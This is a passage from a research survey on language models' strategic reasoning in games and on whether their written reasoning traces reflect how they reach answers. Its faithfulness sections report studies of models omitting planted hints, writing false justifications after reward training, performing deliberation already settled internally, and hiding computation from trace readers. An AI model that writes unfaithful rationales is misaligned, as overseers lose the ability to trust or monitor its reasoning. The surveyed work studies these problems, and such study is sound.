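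Shadarevian and colleagues calculated an equilibrium for 27 of the games and had ten models play against it. The five leading models almost broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra chose a best response to the equilibrium in 99.1 per cent of its decisions. The leading models chose best responses 98 per cent of the time in the easiest third of the games and 93 per cent in the hardest third, although the researchers could score only two of the 16 hardest games.

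Breaking even is easier than playing an equilibrium. In the game of Up and Down, both actions earn 5.5 against a column player who mixes evenly, so a row player who always goes Up would break even. But an opponent who noticed could always choose Left and hold that player to 5. The models in the tournament had this weakness, since they rarely randomised and the strongest almost always gave the same answer to the same situation. By one estimate, an opponent who exploited it would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal against the top models.

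Shadarevian and colleagues also tested the models against computer programs with fixed strategies, which the prompt either disclosed or kept hidden. They scored the replies in five solved games from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 when the strategy was disclosed, and 0.81 and 0.71 when it was hidden. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 in both cases, so it apparently could not use the information. The leading models' scores are good evidence that they can find a best response in a game they have never seen.

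The models may still have drawn on general knowledge of poker, which new rules don't remove. But they would have to adapt that knowledge to the rules at hand, which is much closer to understanding than reciting a stored solution. Their ranking in the betting games also closely matched their ranking in six new games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation.

Another model rated 9,778 of the traces on how much they discussed the opponent, private information and future moves. The models playing the games barely adjusted this mix from one game to another. More reasoning about private information was associated with higher winnings in games where private information mattered most, as was more planning in games that rewarded it. The researchers found no such link for reasoning about the opponent.

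The last result makes sense for a single deal of a zero-sum game. An equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does, so a player can calculate the strategy without knowing anything about the opponent. In a coordination game, no strategy guarantees a match, because the right choice depends on what the other player will choose. This may be why some leading models did badly in Cat and Dog, even though its rules are much simpler than those of these card games.

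### Depth of reasoning in choices and traces

A better test of reasoning about the other player is to measure how many steps of level-k reasoning a model takes. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimated this in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* from 30 choices per model in each of 13 games. They assumed that players' levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ and that players sometimes make mistakes, then found the τ that best fitted the choices. A τ near zero means the choices looked almost random. The table shows the basic versions of three games.

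| Model | Competitive game | Cooperation game | Mixed-motive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |

To explain these differences, the researchers read the three models' traces, or summaries where the full text was unavailable, without knowing which model had written each one. In nearly every trace, o1 looked for the action with the best worst-case payoff. R1 usually assumed that the other player would pursue their own payoff and chose its response accordingly. o3-mini also began by predicting the other player's move, but sometimes switched to comparing worst cases.

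These styles partly match the models' play. Looking for the best worst case is a good strategy in a competitive game, where o1 did best. In the cooperation game, each player earned 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both played safe. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the other earned 7. In one trace, o1 rejected the possible 8 because the safe action guaranteed at least 5. Jia and colleagues regard this as too cautious, but it was reasonable unless o1 had strong reason to expect the other player to cooperate. If *p* is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 8*p* on average and playing safe earns 5 + 2*p*, so cooperating is better only when *p* is above 5/6.

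The match does not hold in the mixed-motive game. Jia and colleagues' example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting guarantees a payoff of 1 and cooperating guarantees nothing. A player who followed the worst-case rule would defect every time, which is also the best response to either move, and would earn a high τ. But o1 scored only 0.14. Either o1 did not act on the rule in its traces, or the description of its style is incomplete.

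Longer traces were not associated with better decisions. Both o1 and R1 produced their shortest traces in the games they played best, while R1's traces for the competitive game contained repeated expressions of self-doubt. Asking other models to reason step by step had mixed effects, according to *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work. With this prompting, Claude 3 Opus's τ rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game but fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in the cooperation game. GPT-4o's fell from 1.54 to 0.51 in the competitive game.

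τ is also a flawed measure of depth, because players at different levels can make the same choice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, players at every level from 1 upwards defect, so a model that always defects may be reasoning one step ahead or ten. Players from level 1 upwards also all make the same choice in a matching game, and in some bargaining games a level-2 player makes the same demand as a level-0 player.

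### Games with a different answer at every level

Zhang and Sarkar avoided this problem by designing four games in which each level up to at least 9 leads to a different action. In one, a player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. The player also receives a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for exactly 1 less. A player who ignores the opponent asks for 70. The best response to 70 is 68, the best response to 68 is 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

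A model might get this right just by continuing to subtract 2. Another game therefore arranges five players in a ring, with bonuses for asking for 3 less than one neighbour or 7 more than the other. From level 0 up, the correct answers are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, so a model that subtracts 3 every time goes wrong at level 4.

Four models played the games in two conditions. In one, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the models had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's earlier moves. The table gives the lowest and highest share of correct answers among the models, using the least noisy records of earlier moves.

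| Game | Level described | Level inferred from moves |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring of five players | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 units by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

When the prompt described the level, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro were usually right, even when the answer took many steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in each game, usually stopping one level short when the target was above 4. In its traces, each best response was nearly always correct but the chain had too few steps, so checking only the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

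This is strong evidence that models can carry out level-k reasoning in games that were not in their training data. But in this condition the prompt told them how many steps to take, which a player in an ordinary game has to judge from what they know about the opponent. The models did much worse when they had to infer the level, at least in two of the four games. They were more often right when the trace discussed what the opponent expected them to do. Sonnet answered correctly in 40 per cent of trials with such a passage and 19 per cent of trials without one. However, it wrote these passages in only 6 per cent of trials, and the comparison combines all four games, so they may have been more common in the easier games.

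### The type of game and the final round

Good play may also depend on details that vary between games of the same type. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested this with Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, four players received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing increased the group's total but reduced the contributor's own.

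If the game might always continue, a player can contribute now to encourage the others to contribute later. That reason disappears in a known final round. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt said that the game had no fixed end than when it gave the number of rounds. But the model almost always contributed its usual amount even when the prompt announced the final round. Teo concludes that the model responded to whether the game was finite or open-ended, without working out what followed from its position in the game. People's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose on average.

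The largest model did respond to some details. When Teo told it the other players' average contribution, it gave more if they gave more, to about the same degree as people do. The lack of a drop in last-round contributions doesn't prove that the model didn't understand the game, because a player may contribute then out of generosity.

Newer models can change their behaviour sharply in the final round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 well-known games. In repeated games that rewarded cooperation, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in round 1 and more than 54 per cent of the time until round 9. In round 10, the last, it never cooperated. The words in the Gemini 3 models' traces changed at the same point, from "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect".

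Gemini 3 Pro therefore used its position in the game as well as the type of game, which is evidence against extending Teo's conclusion to leading models. The games were famous, though, and textbooks teach that players should defect in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds, and its traces mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. Affonso could not tell whether it valued cooperation for its own sake or was not inclined to reason backwards from the last round.

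### Explaining a concept and using it

A teacher can usually assume that a student who clearly defines a Nash equilibrium will also recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways, which exam questions can catch. A model may misunderstand in ways that no person does, so it can pass the same exam without understanding the concept. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the story of fake villages built to impress visitors.

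Seven models had to define 32 concepts from game theory, literature and psychology, and then use them. For game theory, economics PhD students wrote true and false examples for the models to classify. The models also had to write examples to a given specification, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit a concept.

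The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. When the definition was correct, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for inventing and 0.40 for editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying so that 1 would represent chance, because guessing would get half of those questions right. The models got a little over a quarter of the classification questions wrong.

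One objection is that giving a single definition is a weak test of understanding, even for a person. Mancoridis and colleagues repeated the analysis for models that had also classified several examples correctly, and found only modest improvement on further questions. Another objection is that people who understand the concepts might fail the tasks too. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes they think such people would not make. But the paper gives no human scores for comparison, which is an important gap because the argument depends on how models differ from people.

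Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example of a concept and later asked them whether the example was correct. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often contradicted themselves, scoring 0.64 and 0.61 on a scale where 1 is no better than chance. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 rarely did, scoring 0.03 and 0.04. But R1 failed about half of the editing tasks, so inconsistency was not its main problem. All these models are old, and R1 was the only reasoning model in the test of defining and using concepts.

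A test from October 2026 found a smaller gap in some newer models. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models long records of Rock, Paper, Scissors between players who followed simple rules, such as always answering the opponent's last move in a fixed way. The models had to identify each player's rule and predict the next move. When GPT-5 identified the rule correctly, it predicted the move correctly 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Each rule fully determined the next move, so a model that had identified the rule and could apply it should have made no mistakes.

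The records contained all the information the models needed, since a simple statistical program identified every player. Longer records did not help the models and often made them worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much better at applying a rule in its reasoning mode, where it predicted 93.3 per cent of the next moves correctly over all cases, compared with 52.5 per cent in its ordinary chat mode.

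## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

DeepSeek-V4-Flash predicted far more moves correctly when it wrote a trace first. But a trace can help without accurately describing how the model chose its answer. The argument from Claude's trace for "An island" depends on the description being accurate, because its third premise is that the reasoning described in the trace produced the answer.

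### Faithful, correct, plausible and readable traces

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. It is easy to confuse with other good qualities. Suppose a model playing Ihle's game answers "Hawaii" to "An island" and writes that most other models will think of Hawaii first. The trace is correct if they do, plausible if the reason sounds convincing, and readable if a person can follow it. It is faithful only if the model's expectation about the others led it to answer "Hawaii".

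If a model answers "Iceland" because it wrongly expects the others to choose it, and says so in its trace, the trace is faithful despite the mistake. A trace is unfaithful if the model would have answered "Hawaii" anyway and merely added a sentence about what other models will choose, even if that sentence is true and the trace is plausible and readable.

The two cases can't be told apart by their wording, and judging faithfulness from the text alone works badly in practice. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of detecting unfaithful traces. In the tests with Qwen3, a language model that read only the text had an average balanced accuracy of 0.575 over five datasets, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The paper's own detector, which uses Qwen3's internal activations, averaged 0.749.

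### Two routes from the prompt to the answer

When a model writes its answer, its input includes both the prompt and the trace. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, therefore distinguish two routes by which information from the prompt can reach the answer, one through the trace and one direct. A model can use both at once. A faithful trace needs three properties, which can be stated in terms of the prompt *P*, the chain of thought *C* and the answer *A*.

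- **Sufficiency:** H(*A* | *C*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read the trace, is low. A trace that says only "I'll name a famous island" is insufficient.
- **Completeness:** I(*P*; *A* | *C*), the extra information that the prompt gives about the answer once the trace is known, is close to zero. If the prompt happens to mention Madagascar and the model answers "Madagascar" because of it, a trace that leaves this out is incomplete.
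- **Necessity:** Changing the trace would change the answer.

A trace can have some of these properties without the others. One that ends "so I'll answer Hawaii" is sufficient even if the model's answer was already determined before the trace began. A trace would be necessary but incomplete if the model needed it to narrow the choice to tropical islands, but then picked one because of something in the prompt that the trace never mentions.

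The passage Ihle quoted is insufficient because it stops before Claude names an island. It does well on completeness, but only because Claude repeated the task and the words "An island". Completeness also can't settle the dispute about shared bias. If Claude chose an island because its training text mentioned that island often, the cause lies in the network's weights, and comparing the prompt with the trace won't reveal it. Necessity matters most for the third premise, and testing it requires an experiment.

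Hiding a trace and measuring how much the answer changes can still give a misleading picture of faithfulness. Jia, Benton and Easley compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. As judged by four language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of its traces and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 did so in 54.3 per cent. The researchers then hid each trace from the part of the computation that produces the answer and measured how much the answer probabilities shifted. The shift was smaller for Qwen3-8B, although one would expect a larger shift in the more faithful model. Measuring how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the trace correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

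### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness avoids the problem of hidden causes by adding a known one. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to two reasoning models, asking multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or fake metadata containing an answer. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint.

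Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. With a more troubling group of hints, including one that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. Traces that omitted the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for giving a wrong answer that matched the hint. The models learned to give that answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most versions of the test they mentioned the hint in less than 2 per cent of their traces. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

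When researchers repeated the test in 2026 on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, all of them sometimes switched to a wrong answer because of a hint. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely mentioned the hint, while open-weight models mentioned it most. All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model could sometimes answer correctly without help.

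These percentages are uncertain. When Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same R1 traces, Claude 3 Opus rated them much less faithful. For many of the newest models, the researchers could see only a summary of the trace, which may have left out the hint.

The test also shows only whether the model mentions one planted cause. Whether a trace mentions the hint does not establish whether the rest of the trace is accurate. The hint also gives the model an answer, so the test itself creates the direct route that it then finds. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require a trace, and that models might be less able to hide their real reasons on harder tasks.

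### Reversing the question

Models also write misleading rationales when nobody has planted a cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. The researchers had removed pairs that could be ties or had unclear wording, so answering "no" to both questions is a contradiction.

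Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200. In one of those 126 traces, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but if the model had based its answers on the first, it would have answered "yes" to the second question.

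Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its mistakes matched a general tendency to favour "yes" or "no" on questions of that type.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
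| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 0.04% |

Some of these contradictions may arise because different wording leads the model to recall different facts. In those cases, the written reasoning could still be the real basis for the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this can't be the full explanation, because their probes could partly detect the model's lean towards "yes" or "no" before it had written any reasoning. They describe their evidence on the cause as preliminary.

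The very low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but they don't show that their traces are faithful. The researchers treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model that knows both latitudes could answer correctly immediately, then write a suitable explanation, and pass every time.

Rewarding players for giving different answers is the coordination-game equivalent of reversing the question. When Ballestero and colleagues did this, copies of Gemma 3 27B gave matching answers as often as when they were rewarded for matching. If a model gives the same famous answer in both games and writes each time that the rules call for it, at least one of its rationales probably justifies an answer the model had already chosen.

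### Forcing an answer partway through

Another approach is to find out when the model settled on its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after three sentences out of ten, the other seven did not change its choice. They caution that reasoning written after the model reaches a conclusion can still be faithful, just as a person who explains a decision after making it may well be giving the real reasons.

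In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined this method with two others to test DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its activations, forced the model to answer early, and asked another language model whether the unfinished trace indicated an answer yet. When the probes can identify the final answer long before the model reading the trace can, the tested model is writing as if it were still undecided. The researchers call this performative reasoning.

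The measure compares how quickly the probes and the reader became more accurate over a trace. A value near 0 means both improved at about the same rate, as they should if the text reflects the model's progress.

| Model | Questions that mostly need recall (MMLU-Redux) | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

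The difference between easy and hard questions is large, especially for R1. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had been more than 90 per cent confident of its answer from the start. Boppana and colleagues found that stopping R1 on the recall questions as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy.

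But the same model sometimes changed its answer for the reason it gave. In a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe first favoured the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, R1's text mentioned the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe both moved to another option. R1 wrote about reconsidering, realising something or going back on a step 0.020 times per step in traces where the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout, and 0.045 times per step in traces where it was less confident. Such remarks are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, though they also appear when the model has apparently settled on an answer.

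On the recall questions, R1 tended to write about reconsidering after the probe's prediction had shifted, while GPT-OSS-120B tended to do so before. These patterns varied with the analysis settings, so they don't establish whether the text caused the shift or described it.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for similar mismatches in nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each step of a trace, they estimated the probability the model's hidden layers gave to the correct answer, and treated the model as committed when this exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the answer had appeared in the text. The internal and written measures matched on only 61.9 per cent of steps on average. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0 per cent came after the internal estimate had stabilised, while the model continued to write what looked like deliberation.

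Much of that extra text seems to have had no effect on the result. When Li and colleagues replaced it with other text, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy was also 7.8 points higher when they cut the trace off at such a step than when they cut it off at a random step.

They also found that the text and the internal estimate tended to agree less on the tasks where writing a trace improved accuracy most. This seems to conflict with the results for R1, where Boppana and colleagues found the closest match on hard questions. A single planning task strongly influenced the correlation, so it may not hold generally. The two findings are also compatible, because a model may need the first part of its trace to find the answer and then write much more before stating it. On that planning task, the distilled R1 with 32 billion parameters was right 98.3 per cent of the time, although its text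 and internal estimate agreed on only 33 per cent of steps.

Both studies measure when an answer becomes predictable, which is only indirectly related to why the model chose it. Li and colleagues' measure is also rather crude. It tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where the model has settled on a wrong one, and it counts an answer as announced as soon as the words appear in the text, even if the model is merely considering it.

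### A key, a door and a borrowed trace

Cutting off a trace shows what the model would answer with less text. To find out whether the content matters, researchers have to change the text and see whether the choice changes. The experiment closest to a game is in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The only player, gpt-oss-20b, had to move through a nine-by-nine grid, pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the model received a text drawing of the whole grid and was told whether it held the key, but it had no record of its earlier moves. It wrote a trace, typically about 1,500 tokens long, and then chose left, right, up or down.

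The researchers interrupted 1,276 of these decisions at up to 80 points each and made the model choose a direction every time. They defined the commitment point as the earliest point after which the model's preferred direction never changed.

The median commitment point, after which the model's preference no longer changed, was 49 per cent of the way through the trace. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify a sentence in which the model announced its choice. The preference had settled before that sentence in all but about one case in a thousand, and the median lead was 523 tokens, or several paragraphs.

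The model had not settled on a direction at the start, however. The direction it eventually chose had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable direction changed six times on average before the model settled on one. Most of its sentences up to that point described the grid, and afterwards more of them worked out or stated the move.

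Okcu and colleagues then gave the model the drawing from one decision followed by the beginning of a trace from another decision, in which it had chosen a different direction. They did this 396 times, using the first 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the other trace. At every length, the model gave the direction from the other decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the one it had originally chosen for that drawing. Explicitly telling the model to ignore the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8 per cent of cases.

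The researchers interrupted the model and added a single sentence saying that it should double-check and that its second-choice direction was correct. This was often enough to change the model's answer, but it worked less often when the model more strongly favoured the direction it would eventually have chosen.

| Probability of the eventual choice before the added sentence | Switched to the direction in the sentence |
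|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A similar sentence that named no direction changed the preference in 9.6 per cent of cases, so the interruption alone can't explain the result.

### How an early commitment can depend on the text

The model settled on a move long before announcing it, yet abandoned the move because of one added sentence. Both findings can be true because the commitment point describes what happened when nobody interfered. The text the model wrote after that point rarely contained a reason to change the move, but the added sentence did.

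The half of the trace before the commitment point could also have contributed to the decision. By then, the model had usually written hundreds of tokens about the walls, the key and its position, and every later forward pass used that text as input. This is probably part of why the borrowed openings worked, since they described a different situation. A model can therefore depend on its trace to reach a decision and still give a misleading impression of when it decided.

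But the text's influence on the choice doesn't show that the model followed the reasoning in it. The added sentence only claimed that a move was right, without giving an argument, and in most cases the model chose that move even though the drawing showed the whole grid. This is evidence of necessity in the sense of Jia, Benton and Easley, because changing the trace changed the answer. But we would expect the same result from a program that tends to continue a text consistently. The third premise also requires that the particular reasons in the trace make a difference to the answer.

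The experiment was also limited to one fairly small model and one grid layout. The researchers measured the effects by making the model answer straight after the altered text. If it had been free to keep writing, it might have checked the drawing again and corrected itself.

Resampling avoids some of these problems. Researchers remove a sentence from a trace, let the model continue from that point many times, and compare the resulting answers with those it gives when the sentence stays. Because the model writes the new text itself, the text is more likely to be something it would normally write. Boppana and colleagues consider the method effective but say it can take too much compute for very large models and long traces.

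Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's decision by editing its activations. They could predict quite well how decided the model was from the activations for the last 12 tokens before an interruption. But pushing those activations in a particular direction produced the intended move only 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing them entirely with activations from another decision produced it 20.8 per cent of the time. Being able to read information from a network's activations therefore doesn't guarantee that editing them will control its choice.

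A different internal test gives some evidence that traces and answers share a basis. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after writing a rationale. Removing these shared features made the answer much less probable, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. However, some of the features that affected the answer never appeared in the written rationale. The test also covered only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a rationale, so it can't show that writing the rationale produced the answer.

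### Whether the trace made the choice more consistent

Okcu and colleagues also compared the model's choices before and after it had written a trace. They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door, and estimated how much it valued each situation from the moves it chose. The belief-action gap is then the value lost by not choosing the best move under those beliefs:

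*R* = maxₐ E[*g*(*s*ₐ)] − E[*g*(*s*ₓ)].

Here *s*ₐ is the situation that move *a* leads to, *x* is the move the model chose, *g* is the estimated value of a situation, and E is the average over the situations the model might believe it is in.

The gap fell from 0.467 without a trace to 0.268 with one. But on situations the probes had not seen in training, the share of locations they identified exactly fell from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from the model representing the grid more precisely. The results suggest that writing the trace helped the model act on information it already had, which would mean the trace contributed to the choice.

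This conclusion is tentative because the researchers estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so the gaps are not quite on the same scale. The estimated values also predicted only 29.2 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards.

### Why some tasks should require a trace

The best general reason to trust traces comes from the structure of the models. In a single forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late layer's result in earlier layers, the model has to write a token, which the next pass takes in at the first layer. So if a problem needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows, some intermediate results have to go through the text.

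*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of basic operations a model can carry out without passing through something a person can interpret, such as a written token. Operations that can run at the same time count as a single step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the model can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last two.

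For a standard model with *L* layers, *T* tokens of text and *D* numbers in each layer's representation of a token, the depth grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*). For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the depth is at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, or 11,662 at the maximum text length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to this bound, but each token the model writes lets it run the whole network again on the result. If widely held conjectures in complexity theory are right, a shallow network can't solve some planning problems that are manageable with enough consecutive steps. A model should therefore struggle to do much planning in one pass.

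The argument should still apply to most current models. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific rule for what counts as an interpretable step, and find that depth by this measure has grown slowly in open-weight models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who recently said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. However, some proposed designs would greatly increase depth by letting a model pass its internal states forward without turning them into words.

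The argument supports only a fairly modest conclusion. An upper bound of 11,662 steps does not show how much of a game a model can work out in one pass, and 11,662 additions and multiplications may be enough to work out a surprising amount. A model has to do some of the computation in the text only when the task is long enough, and even then the computation need not take the form a reader would expect. The model could in principle store an intermediate result in a sentence whose meaning has little to do with it. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately designed their measure not to account for ordinary training that makes traces harder to understand.

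### From one island to a ring of players

"An island" is close to the easy end of this range. A level-1 player only has to name the island that comes to mind most often, and a model can recall a famous island in a single pass. The task therefore resembles the questions on which R1 had its answer from the start but went through the options anyway. Claude may have used its remarks about Schelling points to choose an island, but it didn't need to, and Ihle's experiment didn't test whether it did.

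One such test would adapt the transplants from the grid world. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, models rarely answered "1" when simply asked for a positive number, but usually did when they had to match a partner. An experimenter could give a model the simple request, followed by the opening of a trace it wrote for the matching game. The opening would have to stop before any number, because a model tends to follow an answer already in its trace. If "1" became much more common, the written reasoning could produce the change by itself. The experimenter could then combine the matching game's prompt with the opening of a trace for the simple request. If the model still nearly always answered "1", the instruction to match would be affecting the answer independently of the trace.

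A game with more steps is a better test of whether the written reasoning produced the answer. In Zhang and Sarkar's ring of five players, a level-9 player has to work out nine best responses in a row, each depending on the one before. A model that does this step by step would probably need to write down at least some of them. But a problem with many steps may also have a shortcut. In the ring, each correct answer is 3 lower than the last, with 10 added whenever the result would fall below 11, so a model that noticed the pattern could calculate the ninth answer directly.

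Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently did not use such a shortcut. At the higher levels, its wrong answers usually fell one level short, as did its traces, and a model that found its answers separately from its written steps would be unlikely to make the same mistake in both. Sonnet might still have decided how many levels to count before it began writing. To help rule that out, researchers could add the missing step to its trace, without stating a final answer, and check whether the answer moves to the next level.

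## What a model represents, what it reports and what it plays

Changing the text of a trace can show whether the trace affects a model's choice, but not whether the model had a better estimate of the other player than the one it wrote down, or whether its move made good use of that estimate. Researchers investigate those two questions by comparing the model's statements with its moves and with its activations, the numbers its network computes while processing the text.

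### Three kinds of evidence about one belief

Suppose two players choose A or B at the same time. If you choose A, you earn 6 points when the other player chooses A and 2 when they choose B. If you choose B, you earn 3 points when they choose A and 5 when they choose B. Let *p* be the probability you assign to the other player choosing A. Choosing A then earns 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p* points on average, and choosing B earns 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 2*p*, so A is better whenever *p* is above one half.

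The same calculation works for any table of payoffs. If *b*(*a*′) is the probability a player gives to the other's action *a*′, and *u*(*a*, *a*′) is what the player earns by choosing *a* against it, the best response is

BR(*b*) = arg maxₐ Σₐ′ *b*(*a*′) *u*(*a*, *a*′),

the action with the highest average payoff under that belief. When *p* is 0.7, A earns 4.8 and B earns 3.6, so a player who holds this belief and chooses B has a belief-action gap of 1.2 points.

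The move alone can't reveal such a gap, because A and B are each the best response to some belief. Researchers need other evidence of what the player expected.

| Evidence | How researchers get a belief from it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Train a probe to estimate the hidden fact | The model may not use the information |
| Statements | Ask the model, or read its trace | The statement may not match what the model used to choose |
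| Moves | Work out which beliefs would justify the move | Many beliefs justify the same move, and the move may be a mistake |

### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on many games in which they know the answer, leaving the language model unchanged. They then test the probe on new games.

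They keep the probe simple so that it has less scope to work out the other player's strategy itself. A model's activations contain traces of everything in the prompt, including that player's past moves. A powerful classifier could count those moves and infer the strategy even if the language model had never done so.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to extract. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, since a network can carry information about past moves that has no effect on its next one. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's choice changes.

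### Three games with hidden information

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) combined these methods to study Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. All three are open-weight models, so the researchers could inspect and edit their activations.

The models played three kinds of game. In the repeated matrix games, a model chose A or B against an opponent who chose A with a fixed but hidden probability. The prompt included the payoffs and up to 30 rounds of history. The poker game expanded Kuhn poker, a simplified game in which each player holds one card, to three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue about a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and has to bluff.

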